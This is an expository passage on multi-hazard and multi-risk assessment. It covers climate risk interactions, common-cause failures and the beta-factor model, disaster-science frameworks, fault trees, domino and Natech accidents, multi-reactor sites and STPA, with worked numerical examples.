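At the simplest level, the assessor considers one driver for each component of a single risk. Simpson and colleagues give the example of railways in the 2018 European heatwave. The hazard was extreme heat, the vulnerability was how much heat the rails could take before they buckled, and the exposure was how long they stayed hot. The response was limited because low rivers restricted shipping, the alternative to rail. Many climate assessments leave out some of these components. Some project the danger of heat from people's exposure, with no driver for vulnerability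 or response.

At the next level, the assessor asks how the several drivers of each component affect each other. For example, wildfires killed more than 100 people in the Greek region of Attica that summer. Heat, drought and strong winds together made the fires severe. An early spring had also made plants grow more, which dried out the soil faster. The authorities coordinated evacuation and firefighting badly.

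At the most complex level, several whole risks interact. During Cape Town's drought of 2015 to 2018, officials feared a "day zero" when the city of four million might run out of water. Wealthy residents invested in private supplies, which threatened the city's income from water charges just as it also stood to lose tourists. The strain on its budget made expensive remedies such as desalination politically riskier. The city's planning scenarios before the drought had not included this combination of risks.

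Simpson and colleagues also distinguish interactions by how they work. In an *aggregate* interaction, separate factors add up. Working outdoors and living in the tropics each increase a person's exposure to heat, and neither causes the other. In a *compound* interaction, factors combine into an effect that none has alone. Wind does little to spread a fire through a wet forest, but it can drive one through a dry forest faster than people can escape. In a *cascading* interaction, one factor triggers the next, and people's response to one risk can be what drives another. As climate change reduces catches in the open sea, small-scale Caribbean fishers tend to move to shallow water, where some of their methods damage coral reefs. Reefs reduce the energy of incoming waves by an average of 97 per cent, so hurricanes hit the coast harder when the reefs are damaged.

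Simpson and colleagues chose the word "compound" partly because it is neutral about whether an interaction raises or lowers a risk. The labels "compound" and "cascading" can overlap. An assessor could call a forest fire after a drought compound, because dry wood and wind combined, or cascading, because the drought killed trees that then burned. The framework helps an assessor look for interactions, but it has no formula for the total risk.

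### Triggering a hazard or making it more likely

The word "cascade" covers links of quite different strength between hazards. In *Hazard interactions and interaction networks (cascades) within multi-hazard methodologies*, Gill and Malamud (2016) distinguish hazards that trigger others from hazards that only make others more likely. They had already applied this distinction to 21 natural hazards in 2014. A hazard triggers another when it pushes conditions past a threshold, as when heavy rain soaks a slope until it slides. It makes another more likely when it moves conditions closer to the threshold without reaching it, as when sinking ground makes a flood more likely the next time the river rises.

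An earthquake can trigger landslides immediately and also make later ones more likely. The magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Nepal in April 2015 and its aftershocks quickly triggered thousands of landslides. At least 69 dammed rivers, and many of the dams caused flooding. The shaking also weakened slopes that hadn't collapsed, so landslides remained more likely for months or years, especially during the monsoon rains. A rescue team needs to know about landslides in the next few days, while someone deciding where to rebuild a village needs to know about the weakened slopes.

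Gill and Malamud (2014) paired each of the 21 hazards with every hazard on the list, including itself, which gives 441 combinations. They judged an interaction possible in 90 of them. The first hazard could trigger the second in 78 and make it more likely in 75, so in most of the 90 it could do both. Other factors can strengthen or weaken a link. For example, urban growth worsens floods triggered by storms, while felling a forest can keep a volcanic eruption from starting a wildfire.

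Hazards can also combine even when neither causes the other. Pacaya, a volcano near Guatemala City, erupted on 27 May 2010, two days before Tropical Storm Agatha arrived. Ash from the eruption blocked the city's drains and made the storm's flooding worse. Ash and heavy rain together also made buildings collapse.

Adding a link between two hazards to a risk estimate can count the same harm twice. Earthquakes cause most tsunamis, so a long record of tsunamis already includes the ones that earthquakes triggered. Gill and Malamud report an argument by Marzocchi and colleagues (2012) that a 50-year forecast therefore needs no extra term for earthquake-triggered tsunamis. An hour after a large undersea earthquake, however, the chance of a tsunami is far above its long-run average, so a forecast that ignored the link would be far too low.

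### Vulnerability changes between events

*Why We Can No Longer Ignore Consecutive Disasters*, a review by de Ruiter, Couasnon and colleagues, covers disasters that strike a place before it has recovered from an earlier one. The first disaster can change the hazard, exposure and vulnerability for the second, but assessments often use the same vulnerability figure for both. Haiti was still recovering from several tropical cyclones when an earthquake in 2010 left 1.5 million people homeless. The earthquake then contributed to the return of cholera after more than a century, which put further pressure on the country's health services.

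Buildings show the effect most clearly. Nepal's earthquake in April 2015 had a magnitude 7.3 aftershock 17 days later, far too soon for people to have repaired their houses. Some invented figures illustrate the consequences. Suppose an earthquake hits a town of 1,000 sound houses, destroys 100 and cracks 400. A second one of equal strength destroys 10 per cent of the sound houses, as before, but 40 per cent of the cracked ones:

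$$500 \times 0.10 + 400 \times 0.40 = 210$$

An assessor who applied the original 10 per cent to all 900 remaining houses would predict a loss of only 90. The second earthquake would have destroyed 150 if builders had repaired half of the cracked houses before it struck. The loss therefore depends on the strength of the earthquakes, the time between them and the speed of repair, which is part of response.

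Exposure may change in the opposite direction. Families who have moved into tents can't be crushed by their houses, so the second earthquake could destroy more buildings and still kill fewer people. But the tents leave the families more exposed to the monsoon.

Whether two disasters count as consecutive also depends on the size of the area. About 20 cyclones hit the Philippines each year, as de Ruiter and colleagues note, so the national government is nearly always recovering from one when the next arrives. Only one of them is likely to damage a given village in a season. The village might reasonably assess each cyclone separately, but the government has to ask whether its rescue teams and money will last the whole year.

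Measures against one hazard can increase vulnerability to another. A European Geosciences Union blog post gives the example of a house on stilts, which is safer in a flood but more vulnerable in an earthquake. A measure can also reduce other risks. For Cape Town, clearing invasive plants from the land that feeds its reservoirs is the cheapest way to gain water, and according to Simpson and colleagues it also reduces the risks of wildfire and biodiversity loss.

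### Common cause

Two things can also fail together because they share a weakness. Engineers often install a second pump in case one breaks. If each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same year is 1 in 10,000. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that a shared cause can defeat such a backup. Both pumps may stand in a basement that floods, or the same technician may fit the same wrong part to each. Nuclear engineers have led the study of these failures, and a 1975 US reactor safety study contained the first guideline on modelling them.

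A common cause differs from a cascade in that neither pump makes the other fail, so it needs a different remedy. A wall between the pumps would protect one from the other's explosion, but it wouldn't protect either from a design fault they share.

The simplest way to put a number on this is the beta-factor model. The Greek letter β (beta) stands for the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto model, since the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. If each of two components fails with probability $p$, then approximately

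$$P(\text{both fail}) = \beta p + \big((1-\beta)\,p\big)^2$$

The first term is the chance of a common cause. The second is the chance that both components happen to fail separately.

ReliaSoft's *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from a maker of reliability software, gives the example of two computer disks that hold the same data. The probability of losing both within a year is 0.0003 if the disks fail independently, but it rises to 0.0016, about five times as high, if a common cause can also make both fail.

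The model is crude. As the software company PTC's *Beta Factor Model* explains, it assumes that a common cause makes every component in the group fail. This assumption matters little with two components, but with ten it may be badly wrong, because a faulty batch of parts might affect only three of them. Engineers also have more detailed models, but these need more data.

### Two services

A hospital has one online service for appointments and another for prescriptions. Each fails with probability 0.01 a year. If the failures are independent, both services fail in the same year with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Now suppose a tenth of each service's failures have a common cause, perhaps because both services run in the same data centre or rely on the same AI model. The probability becomes

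$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 = 0.001081$$

which is roughly eleven times higher, even though each service is exactly as reliable as before.

Suppose the failure of either service alone costs 10 units of money. Both failing together costs 50 rather than 20, because staff can use either service to look up a patient's records if the other is down, but have no fallback when both are down.

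| | Independent failures | A tenth have a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| Neither service fails | 98.01% | 98.11% |
| Exactly one fails | 1.98% | 1.78% |
| Both fail | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Expected loss | 0.203 | 0.232 |

An assessor who treated the two services separately would calculate an expected loss of 0.01 × 10 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2. If the services fail independently, the true figure is 0.203, so this estimate is 1.5 per cent too low. With the common cause, the true figure is about 16 per cent above the simple sum. The common cause makes the worst outcome eleven times as likely but has a much smaller effect on the average loss. It also makes a year without any failure slightly more likely, because some of the failures now happen in the same year.

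The expected loss can be written as

$$0.2 + 30\,q$$

where $q$ is the probability that both services fail, and 30 is the extra cost of losing both at once (50 instead of 20). If there were no extra cost, the expected loss would be 0.2 whatever the value of $q$. A common cause on its own only moves losses around between good years and bad ones. It changes the average when two failures together cost more, or less, than the sum of their separate costs.

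An interaction may barely change the average when the joint loss is moderate, but it changes the average substantially when the joint loss is hundreds of times larger than the separate ones. If losing both services caused a loss of 5,000, say because patients received the wrong drugs, the expected loss would be about 0.7 if the failures were independent and 5.6 with the common cause.

Which figure matters depends on who bears the loss. A hospital that can absorb a loss of 40 but not of 50 should care mainly about the chance of losing both services, which has risen from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 925. A company that insures a thousand hospitals can usually work with the average. But if the hospitals all use the same data centre, one failure there could affect all of them at once, and the insurer also has to consider the chance of a loss too large to absorb.

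Adding a third service that could stand in for the other two would help little if all three shared the common cause. They would all fail with probability 0.001 plus a negligible amount, so the third service would reduce the probability of a complete failure by only about 7 per cent, compared with 99 per cent if the failures were independent. The hospital would gain more by moving one of its existing services to another data centre.

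### When adding is good enough

Assessors add risks because it is easy, and often that is fine. The expected total loss is exactly the sum of the expected losses whenever the combined loss is the sum of the separate losses, even if the events are closely linked. For example, one storm might flood two warehouses at opposite ends of a town, and the owner can repair each without delaying the other. The expected total damage is the sum of the expected damage to each warehouse, however often they flood together.

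The sum is also adequate when a joint event is rare and adds only a modest extra loss, as with the independent hospital services. The 1.5 per cent error there is much smaller than the uncertainty in most of the figures in a risk assessment. Even the 16 per cent error with the common cause would rarely change a decision that depended only on the average.

Adding separate estimates of harm works badly when the harms require the same limited resources. If a hospital has 20 intensive care beds, it can handle two emergencies that each need 15 beds in different months, but 10 patients will go without a bed if both happen together. Simpson and colleagues describe a similar problem from 2020, when communities in the United States, India, Fiji and Bangladesh had to evacuate from floods and cyclones while under orders to stay at home or keep their distance because of COVID-19. A crowded shelter would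 protect people from the storm but help the virus spread.

Adding risks together also works badly for estimating how bad things could get. A government deciding how much emergency money to keep can't rely on the sum of the average losses, or on the sum of the worst cases for each risk. If the events are independent, the worst cases will rarely coincide, and a government that added them up would keep far too much. If the events share a cause, adding the worst cases may be about right, or even too low if the losses make each other worse.

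### When interactions reduce the total

Interactions can also reduce the total risk. In 2018, drought hit northern and central Europe while southern Europe had more rain than usual. Farmers in parts of the north and centre lost up to half their crops, but favourable conditions in the south helped prevent larger price rises. Simpson and colleagues mention the name "water seesaw" for this pattern. An assessor who treated the two regions' harvests as independent would overestimate the chance of a continent-wide shortage. But a good harvest in Spain doesn't compensate a farmer in Sweden, so the interaction lowers the risk to consumers more than the risk to growers.

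One hazard may also make another less likely. De Ruiter and colleagues list this as a type of consecutive disaster, alongside triggering. Gill and Malamud give the example of a storm that keeps fires from spreading after buildings collapse.

Losses can also overlap. Suppose a flood would destroy 60 per cent of a house's value and an earthquake 70 per cent. If both strike before anyone rebuilds, and the earthquake destroys 70 per cent of what the flood left, the total loss is 60 + 28 = 88 per cent, not 130. The flood may also weaken the house, so the earthquake could destroy more of what remains, but the total still can't exceed 100 per cent. The assessor has to account for both the increase in vulnerability and the decrease in the value at stake.

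### More combinations than data

An assessor who takes interactions seriously soon has too many to examine. Among $n$ risks there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so doubling the number of risks roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Ten risks form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. The 24 kinds of AI risk that Saeri and colleagues asked experts to rate form 276 pairs and 2,024 groups of three. Counting the direction of each link doubles the number of pairs, and each pair may interact in several ways.

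Many of these combinations can be ruled out quickly. Gill and Malamud identified only 90 of their 441 combinations, about a fifth, as possible interactions. They could reject the rest partly because researchers understand the physics of earthquakes and storms fairly well. A link between, say, disinformation and unemployment is harder to rule out.

Data on combinations of events grow much more slowly than the number of possible combinations, because two events happen together less often than either happens alone. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a pair of services like those in the example. With the common cause, a double failure would occur at one of them about once in nine years, so there is about a one in three chance of seeing none in a decade. Ten years without a double failure would therefore be weak evidence that the services fail independently, although managers might well find it reassuring.

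The climate literature has the same difficulty. Ferrario, Sanò and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing data-driven methods for climate multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment*, reviewed 153 papers, mostly on machine learning, and found that studies that map several hazards often just combine a separate map for each, without examining how the hazards interact. Rusk and colleagues (2022), for example, listed ways in which floods, landslides and wildfires affect each other in the Hindu Kush and Himalaya, but did not quantify them. Machine learning alone doesn't solve the problem, because the training data often contain very few cases of the conditions that lead to damage.

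Researchers can estimate some joint probabilities with a *copula*, a mathematical function that describes how variables depend on each other, separately from how each one behaves on its own. For instance, they can use one to estimate how often a river and the sea will be high at the same time. But the many families of copulas differ in how strongly they link extreme values. Two copulas may fit ordinary years equally well and still give different probabilities for the rare year in which both river and sea are dangerously high. According to Ferrario and colleagues, the method also becomes harder to use as the number of variables grows.

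Simpson and colleagues accept that many assessments will have to start at the simpler levels, and they want assessors to update those assessments as evidence on interactions comes in. An assessor who has time to study only a few links should probably begin with shared dependencies and shared emergency services. A single one may connect dozens of risks, and assessors can find them before anything has failed by asking what each system relies on.

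## Multi-risk frameworks in disaster science and industrial safety

Assessments differ in how many interactions they include. The geophysicist Jochen Zschau sorted them into four levels in a chapter of the Disaster Risk Management Knowledge Centre's *Science for Disaster Risk Management 2017*, a European survey of the field. Other researchers have since adopted his levels, though the boundaries between them are not always clear.

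### Zschau's four levels

A *single-risk* assessment covers one hazard. A *multilayer single-hazard* assessment covers several but treats each separately. A *multi-hazard risk* assessment adds the links between hazards, and a full *multi-risk* assessment also includes how one event changes the vulnerability of people or buildings to the next.

The earlier example of a town where an earthquake destroys 100 of 1,000 houses and cracks another 400 can show what each level contributes. Suppose such an earthquake strikes in 1 year out of 100. The river floods the town in 1 year out of 50 and destroys 5 per cent of the houses. An earthquake can also break the levee, and in 30 per cent of cases the river comes through before anyone repairs it. Such a flood destroys 5 per cent of the remaining undamaged houses, but 20 per cent of the cracked ones.

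| Level | What the assessor counts | Data needed | Houses lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-risk | Ordinary floods | Flood frequency and damage | 1.00 |
| Multilayer single-hazard | Earthquakes as well | The same for earthquakes, in the same unit of loss | 2.00 |
| Multi-hazard risk | Floods through the broken levee | How often earthquakes break it, and how long repairs take | 2.14 |
| Multi-risk | The weakness of cracked houses | Flood damage to houses that are already cracked | 2.32 |

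The average loss rises by only 16 per cent between the multilayer and the multi-risk assessment, but the difference is larger in the year when the earthquake breaks the levee and the river floods. An assessor who ignored the cracks would expect to lose 145 houses that year, while the true figure would be 205. An official deciding how many tents to store would want to use the larger figure.

Menoni, Bonadonna and colleagues (2017) point out in *Recording disaster losses for improving risk modelling capacities* that engineers need data from a statistically meaningful number of damaged buildings to draw a vulnerability curve. Many curves exist for homes, but far fewer for industrial facilities and fewer still for infrastructure. For volcanoes, reliable curves exist only for roofs that collapse under ash. There are hardly any curves for buildings that another hazard has already damaged.

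Models can underestimate the damage from even a well-studied hazard. On 11 May 2011, a magnitude 5.2 earthquake struck the Spanish city of Lorca. Menoni and colleagues compared the damage that surveyors found with a simulation based on the age, type and height of the buildings. The simulation underestimated the damage, most of all in the worst categories. It left out factors such as the buildings' state of repair and irregular shapes. A magnitude 4.5 foreshock may also have weakened some buildings first, the kind of effect that only a multi-risk assessment would include.

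Zschau's levels do not explicitly cover changes in exposure. In *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* (2023), Hochrainer-Stigler, Šakić Trogrlić and colleagues give the example of people who lose their homes in a fire and move to a flood plain. The researchers think a full multi-risk assessment should include such moves.

MATRIX, a European research project that ran from 2010 to 2013, tested multi-risk methods on Naples, Cologne and the French West Indies. According to the European Commission's account of the project, the total risk is likely to be greater than the sum of its parts when interactions are counted. That is true of the invented town, but interactions can also spread losses out and soften their effect, as they did with Europe's harvests in 2018.

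### Six steps along the Danube

Zschau's levels classify assessments but do not cover how to carry one out. The framework of Hochrainer-Stigler and colleagues has six steps for doing so, and its central idea is dependency. If nothing in a system depends on anything else, an assessor can treat each risk separately. As dependencies grow stronger, failures spread, until most of the danger comes from the dependencies themselves. One measure of this is the share of failures caused by other failures. If a flood closes 10 firms and another 30 close because they relied on those 10, the share is 75 per cent.

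The EU-funded project MYRIAD-EU developed the framework and tested it in five regions. One was the Danube region, where the pilot covered 14 countries and examined how the effects of disasters spread from one place to another.

**Defining the system.** The assessor decides which people, assets, hazards and institutions to include, and for whom the assessment is made. These choices can determine the result. Suppose a dike would cost 120 million euros and prevent 100 million in losses at home, plus 50 million in neighbouring countries whose factories buy parts from the protected area. A national government counting only its own losses would reject the dike, but an assessor counting the whole region's would approve it. If the dike also pushed water downstream and caused 60 million in extra damage there, the regional benefit would fall to 90 million, and the regional assessor would reject it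 too. The Danube team found that it had to choose consciously which places, hazards and links between hazards to leave out.

**Direct risk** covers losses from contact with the hazard itself, such as a drowned family or a flooded factory. The assessor and the people concerned agree on what to measure, such as deaths, property damage or the share of the population that loses money.

**Indirect risk** is the risk of losses that spread through dependencies after the direct damage. A flooded factory in Hungary, for example, might stop an assembly line in Austria that the river never reaches. The Danube team used agent-based modelling, which simulates many individual actors and their responses to one another. The team showed early results to a focus group, which discussed how floods, earthquakes and droughts affect different sectors and the implications for cross-border policy.

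Indirect losses are much harder to check than direct ones. Menoni and colleagues report that models built for ordinary economic forecasting tend to overstate them, and that their estimates differ by 70 to 85 per cent from the results of surveys after real disasters. These models assume that the usual links between firms persist, but in a disaster firms find other suppliers and draw on their stocks. This evidence dates from the 1990s, and newer models may do better. Indirect losses also matter more in large disasters. Hallegatte found in a study of Louisiana that they became significant only once direct losses exceeded 50 billion euros.

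In risk evaluation, decision makers judge which risks they can accept. An insurer may need to consider only the direct losses it has promised to cover and how much capital to hold against them. A government has to consider whether it could pay for the direct losses and, if not, how much worse indirect losses would become.

Some risk-reduction measures protect single elements, as when a household raises its electrical sockets above flood level. Others change the dependencies between elements. A government could build a dike so that a flood no longer reaches a town's main employer, or subsidise insurance so that flooded families can keep spending money in local shops. A firm usually knows only its own suppliers and perhaps their suppliers, so it can't manage the whole supply chain. A regulator can see more of the chain but may know little about what a particular firm can change.

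To plan such measures, the Danube team used a method called DAPP-MR. It helps planners set out possible sequences of measures for each sector and switch between them as conditions change.

**The future system.** Climate, population and land use will change, and measures such as a new dike will change the system itself, so the assessor repeats the steps from the start. The original framework had six steps in a linear sequence. Its designers made it circular after a workshop in April 2022, where the 62 participants wanted more emphasis on the connections between steps.

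### What the pilot teams reported

In 2023 nobody had yet used the framework on a real region. *Operationalising Systemic Multi-Hazard and Multi-Risk Assessment* (Hochrainer-Stigler, Šakić Trogrlić et al., 2026) describes how teams fared using it in Scandinavia, Veneto, the North Sea, the Canary Islands and the Danube region. The paper draws on project documents, an open-ended survey of each team's leaders and a later focus group with them.

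The teams most valued how the six steps helped them organise a complex problem. The Scandinavian team used the steps to identify water-related risks as central and to work out whether to approach national or local officials. The North Sea team used them to plan its workshops. Separating direct from indirect risk also helped several teams explain why a disaster could harm a sector it didn't hit directly.

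Defining the system caused the most trouble. The Canary Islands team called this step "highly ambiguous" because the team had to choose hazards, set goals, reconcile sectors with different priorities and examine who governed what, all at once. Each team set its system's boundaries differently, which suited local needs but made the five regions hard to compare.

Data on indirect risk were hard to find even in Scandinavia, which has better records than most places. Physical scientists had little experience with interviews and workshops. The project's software and planning tools became available after the framework and didn't fit its steps well, so the Canary Islands team described a "fragmented experience" and the Veneto team reported only "moderate use". The teams asked for worked examples and a simpler version of the framework for users with less time or a narrower question.

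Šakić Trogrlić, Reiter and colleagues (2024) had already identified several of these obstacles in workshops in the same five regions. Their paper, *Challenges in assessing and managing multi-hazard risks*, reports five main challenges, including governance, a lack of data and the difficulty of turning science into policy.

The 2026 study is good evidence of what the framework is like to use, and it reports complaints frankly, but it is weak evidence that the framework improves assessments. Its authors designed the framework or worked on the pilots, and no team assessed a similar region without the framework for comparison. No one tested whether the resulting estimates were more accurate or led to better decisions. The claim that certain workshops would have been impossible without the framework therefore rests on the organisers' judgement.

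Machine learning offers another way to study several hazards at once, and Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 153 papers on this approach. They searched the Scopus database for English-language papers from 2010 to 2024, with separate searches for data, hazards, risk and future scenarios. They screened the papers by title, abstract and full text, and reclassified them by Zschau's levels because authors use terms such as "multi-risk" very inconsistently.

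Lead authors from Europe wrote 35.5 per cent of the papers, those from East Asia 27 per cent and those from North America 21.1 per cent. Less than 5 per cent of lead authors came from Africa, South America and Oceania combined, although 5 per cent of case studies were set in Africa alone. This imbalance matters for the upper levels of Zschau's scale. A model trained on flood damage to well-built houses in rich countries may mislead an assessor in a town where most houses are made of mud brick. Ferrario and colleagues did not give the papers numerical quality scores, so the review is a better guide to what researchers have tried than to what works.

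### Fault trees and event trees

Interactions are easier to analyze in industrial safety than in disaster science, because engineers have drawings of the systems they assess. They use two standard diagrams to trace how a failure in one part affects the others.

A *fault tree* starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed it in the early 1960s to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile. An AND gate means that all the causes below it have to occur, and an OR gate means that any one is enough.

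Suppose a petrol tank will overflow if its gauge sticks during filling and the emergency switch then fails to stop the flow. The gauge sticks once in ten years. The switch fails if it is broken or if a technician left it disabled after a test, and each of these has a 1 per cent chance. Then

$$\text{Overflows per year} = 0.1 \times (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.002$$

or one in 500 years. The tree also shows which combinations of failures are just enough to cause the overflow, called *minimal cut sets*. There are two here: a stuck gauge with a broken switch, and a stuck gauge with a disabled one. If a single mistake by the technician could disable gauge and switch together, that mistake would be a common cause and a cut set by itself, and the multiplication would be far too optimistic.

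An *event tree* works forwards from the overflow to its possible consequences. If the escaping vapour ignites in 20 per cent of cases, an explosion happens 0.0004 times a year, or once in 2,500 years. Further branches can cover whether the alarm sounds, whether anyone is nearby and whether the sprinklers work. Each branch has a probability, given the events before it. Each complete path through the tree is a scenario with a frequency and consequences, as in Kaplan and Garrick's triplets.

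The overflow at the Buncefield fuel depot in England on 11 December 2005 closely followed this pattern. A gauge stuck while a tank was filling with petrol, and the independent switch that should have stopped the flow didn't work. Vapour from the spilled petrol exploded, injuring 43 people but killing nobody, and the fire engulfed more than 20 other tanks.

### Domino accidents

Engineers call a fire that spreads from one tank to others a *domino accident*. The initial fire or explosion damages nearby equipment through heat, blast or flying fragments, and the damaged equipment then causes further accidents. A conventional assessment that treats each tank separately will miss most of the harm.

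Cozzani, Antonioni and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative assessment of domino and NaTech scenarios in complex industrial areas*, set out one approach for both domino accidents and industrial accidents that natural hazards trigger. For a domino accident, the assessor estimates the frequency of the initial event, $f$, and the probability $P_i$ that it damages each neighbouring tank $i$. If the tanks fail independently once the initial event has happened, the frequency of any particular combination is

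$$f_{\text{combination}} = f \times \prod_{\text{damaged}} P_i \times \prod_{\text{undamaged}} (1 - P_i)$$

The symbol $\prod$ means that the assessor multiplies the probabilities for all the tanks concerned.

In a hypothetical depot, an explosion that happens on average 0.0004 times a year would by itself kill 2 people. It has a 50 per cent chance of setting off tank A, which would kill 5 more, and a 20 per cent chance of setting off tank B, which is near an office and would kill 20 more.

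| Tanks set off | Probability after the explosion | Frequency per year | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 40% | 0.00016 | 2 |
| A only | 40% | 0.00016 | 7 |
| B only | 10% | 0.00004 | 22 |
| Both | 10% | 0.00004 | 27 |

On average, an explosion kills 8.5 people, more than four times as many as an assessor who considered only the first tank would expect. Tank B contributes most to the increase, even though it is less likely to explode than tank A. Moving the office might therefore save more lives than fitting a better switch to the first tank, depending on how much each would cost.

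Adding deaths in this way works only if the tanks threaten different people. Someone within reach of both A and B can die only once, so an assessor has to cap that person's probability of death at 100 per cent. The number of combinations also doubles with every additional tank. Two neighbours give four combinations, but 20 give more than a million, so assessors discard the least likely ones.

A blast damages a tank immediately, but a fire may take many minutes to weaken its steel. Firefighters who arrive early can cool the tank with water, so the probability of escalation depends partly on how far away the fire station is.

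### When a natural hazard starts the accident

Engineers call an industrial accident triggered by a natural hazard a *Natech* accident, from "natural" and "technological". The calculation resembles the one for domino accidents, with an earthquake or flood in place of the first explosion. The assessor considers several strengths of the hazard, each with its own frequency, and uses vulnerability curves to estimate the chance that it damages each piece of equipment.

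The main difference is how many things fail at once. Suppose a depot has 20 tanks, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a major leak from ordinary causes. The chance of at least two such leaks in the same year is about 2 in a million. Suppose also that a flood reaches the depot in 1 year out of 100 and has a 10 per cent chance of lifting any given tank off its base. At least two tanks would then leak in about 61 per cent of floods, or roughly 6 years in 1,000, which is around 3,000 times as often as from ordinary causes.

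A flood that endangers an industrial plant can also disable its safeguards. In August 2017, Hurricane Harvey flooded the Arkema chemical plant in Crosby, Texas, which stored organic peroxides that catch fire if they get too warm. The plant had several layers of protection, but all of them were vulnerable to deep water. According to the US Chemical Safety Board, it lost its main power supply and then its backup generators. Workers moved the chemicals to refrigerated trailers, but the water disabled those too, and the contents of all nine eventually burned. More than 200 residents had to leave their homes, and 21 people sought medical attention after exposure to the fumes.

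Knowing what makes equipment vulnerable can suggest cheap remedies. For example, empty tanks are more likely to float than full ones, so an operator who expects a flood can partly fill them. But few vulnerability curves exist for industrial facilities, which limits how much anyone should trust numerical risk estimates. In much of Europe, there is also no authority officially in charge of floods that cause chemical fires, because separate agencies handle floods and factory safety.

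### Several reactors on one site

Nuclear engineers had the most advanced probabilistic assessments in industry, but before 2011 they nearly always assessed one reactor at a time and expressed the result as the frequency of core damage per year of operation. A study of the planned two-reactor Seabrook station in New Hampshire, completed in 1983, was an early exception.

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut off the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan from the power grid, and the tsunami that followed flooded most of its emergency generators. The cores of three of its six reactors melted. The accidents also made each other worse. An explosion at unit 1 damaged cables and hoses that workers had laid to help neighbouring units. Hydrogen from unit 3 passed through shared pipes into the building of unit 4, which was not running, and exploded there. In one case, sharing equipment helped. A single air-cooled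 generator at unit 6 survived, and the operators used it to supply unit 5 as well, and neither reactor melted.

After the accident, assessing whole sites went from a specialist interest to a widespread concern. The International Atomic Energy Agency published a method, *Technical Approach to Probabilistic Safety Assessment for Multiple Reactor Units*, in 2019. Assessors now have to ask which events could hit several reactors, what equipment and staff the reactors share, and how an accident at one would hinder work at the others. For example, a site's emergency team may be large enough to handle one damaged reactor but much too small to handle three.

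Multi-risk frameworks also measure risk for the whole site rather than for each reactor. Suppose each of two reactors has a 2 in 100,000 chance a year of core damage, and in a quarter of those cases the other reactor's core is damaged too. A regulator who assesses each reactor separately finds the same 2 in 100,000 however often accidents affect both. For the site, the chance of at least one damaged core is 3.5 in 100,000, and the chance of two is 0.5 in 100,000. If the accidents were independent, the chance of two damaged cores in the same year would be only 4 in 10 billion. A regulator who limits only the risk of each reactor therefore learns little about the chance of a double accident, and allows the total risk to grow with every reactor a company adds to the site.

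### Accidents in which every part works

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that adding more links to a fault tree is not enough, because methods built around chains of failures miss accidents in which no part fails. In these accidents, the parts do what their designers specified, but the combination is dangerous.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander was lost in December 1999, probably because of an interaction between parts that each worked as specified. Investigators thought the most likely cause was a brief signal that the sensors in its legs produced as the legs unfolded. The software treated this signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines while the lander was still about 40 metres above the ground. Designers knew that the sensors could produce such signals, but the software's specification didn't require it to ignore them. A backup running the same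 software would have failed in the same way.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. An accident happens when the people and machines that control a process fail to keep it within safe limits, whether or not anything has broken. Her method of analysis, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps, which *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) explains in detail. For the petrol tank, they would go roughly as follows:

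1. The analysts list the losses they want to prevent, such as deaths, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA a hazard is a dangerous state of the system, here petrol escaping from the tank, rather than any potential source of harm.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands and what information comes back. The supervisor opens and closes the tank's valve and watches the gauge, while a pipeline company sets the rate of flow.
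3. They look for unsafe commands. A command can be dangerous if nobody gives it, if someone gives it in the wrong situation, if it comes too early or too late, or if it stops too soon or lasts too long. Closing the valve too late would cause an overflow.
4. They ask how each unsafe command could come about. The gauge might stick, but the pipeline company might also raise the flow without telling the supervisor, who then closes the valve at what would have been the right time.

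In the scenario with the faster flow, the gauge, the valve and both people work as usual, so a fault tree that lists only broken parts would not include it. A more reliable valve wouldn't help, but requiring the company to announce changes in flow might.

The mathematics of probabilistic assessment can represent accidents in which no part breaks. A fault tree can include the event "the flow rises without warning", and Kaplan and Garrick's triplets allow any scenario. But someone has to think of the scenario before they can add it, and a method focused on components makes that less likely. Analysts do often include human error and common causes, so Leveson's objection applies better to narrow fault trees than to the best nuclear assessments.

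George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer, defended quantitative risk assessment more generally in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004). He conceded that such assessments handle software failures, safety culture and design errors poorly or not at all. But he argued that they cover thousands of scenarios, reveal interactions between subsystems that teams working separately would overlook, and give people with different expertise something definite to discuss. He wanted decision-makers to use the numbers only alongside other evidence.

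A direct comparison suggests that the methods overlap more than the dispute implies. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2019) applied STPA and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to the same collision avoidance system for cars. Both methods found nearly all the types of hazard. FMEA found more hazards from failed components, while STPA found more from software errors and from interactions between components. This fits Leveson's argument, though the difference for interactions was small. The study also covered only one system and didn't test fault trees or a full probabilistic assessment.

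The remaining disagreement is about probabilities. STPA doesn't produce them, and Leveson regards this as an advantage when the cause is a flawed design, since there may be no failure rate to measure. An assessor who leaves out such causes because they have no rate is effectively giving them a probability of zero. But an analysis that finds 40 ways for a tank to overflow doesn't show which three an operator should fix first. An operator can use STPA to find scenarios and probabilistic assessment to rank those that have data. For the rest, the operator can change the design where that is cheap, and otherwise has to rely on judgement.

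## Applying the climate-risk model to the EU AI Act

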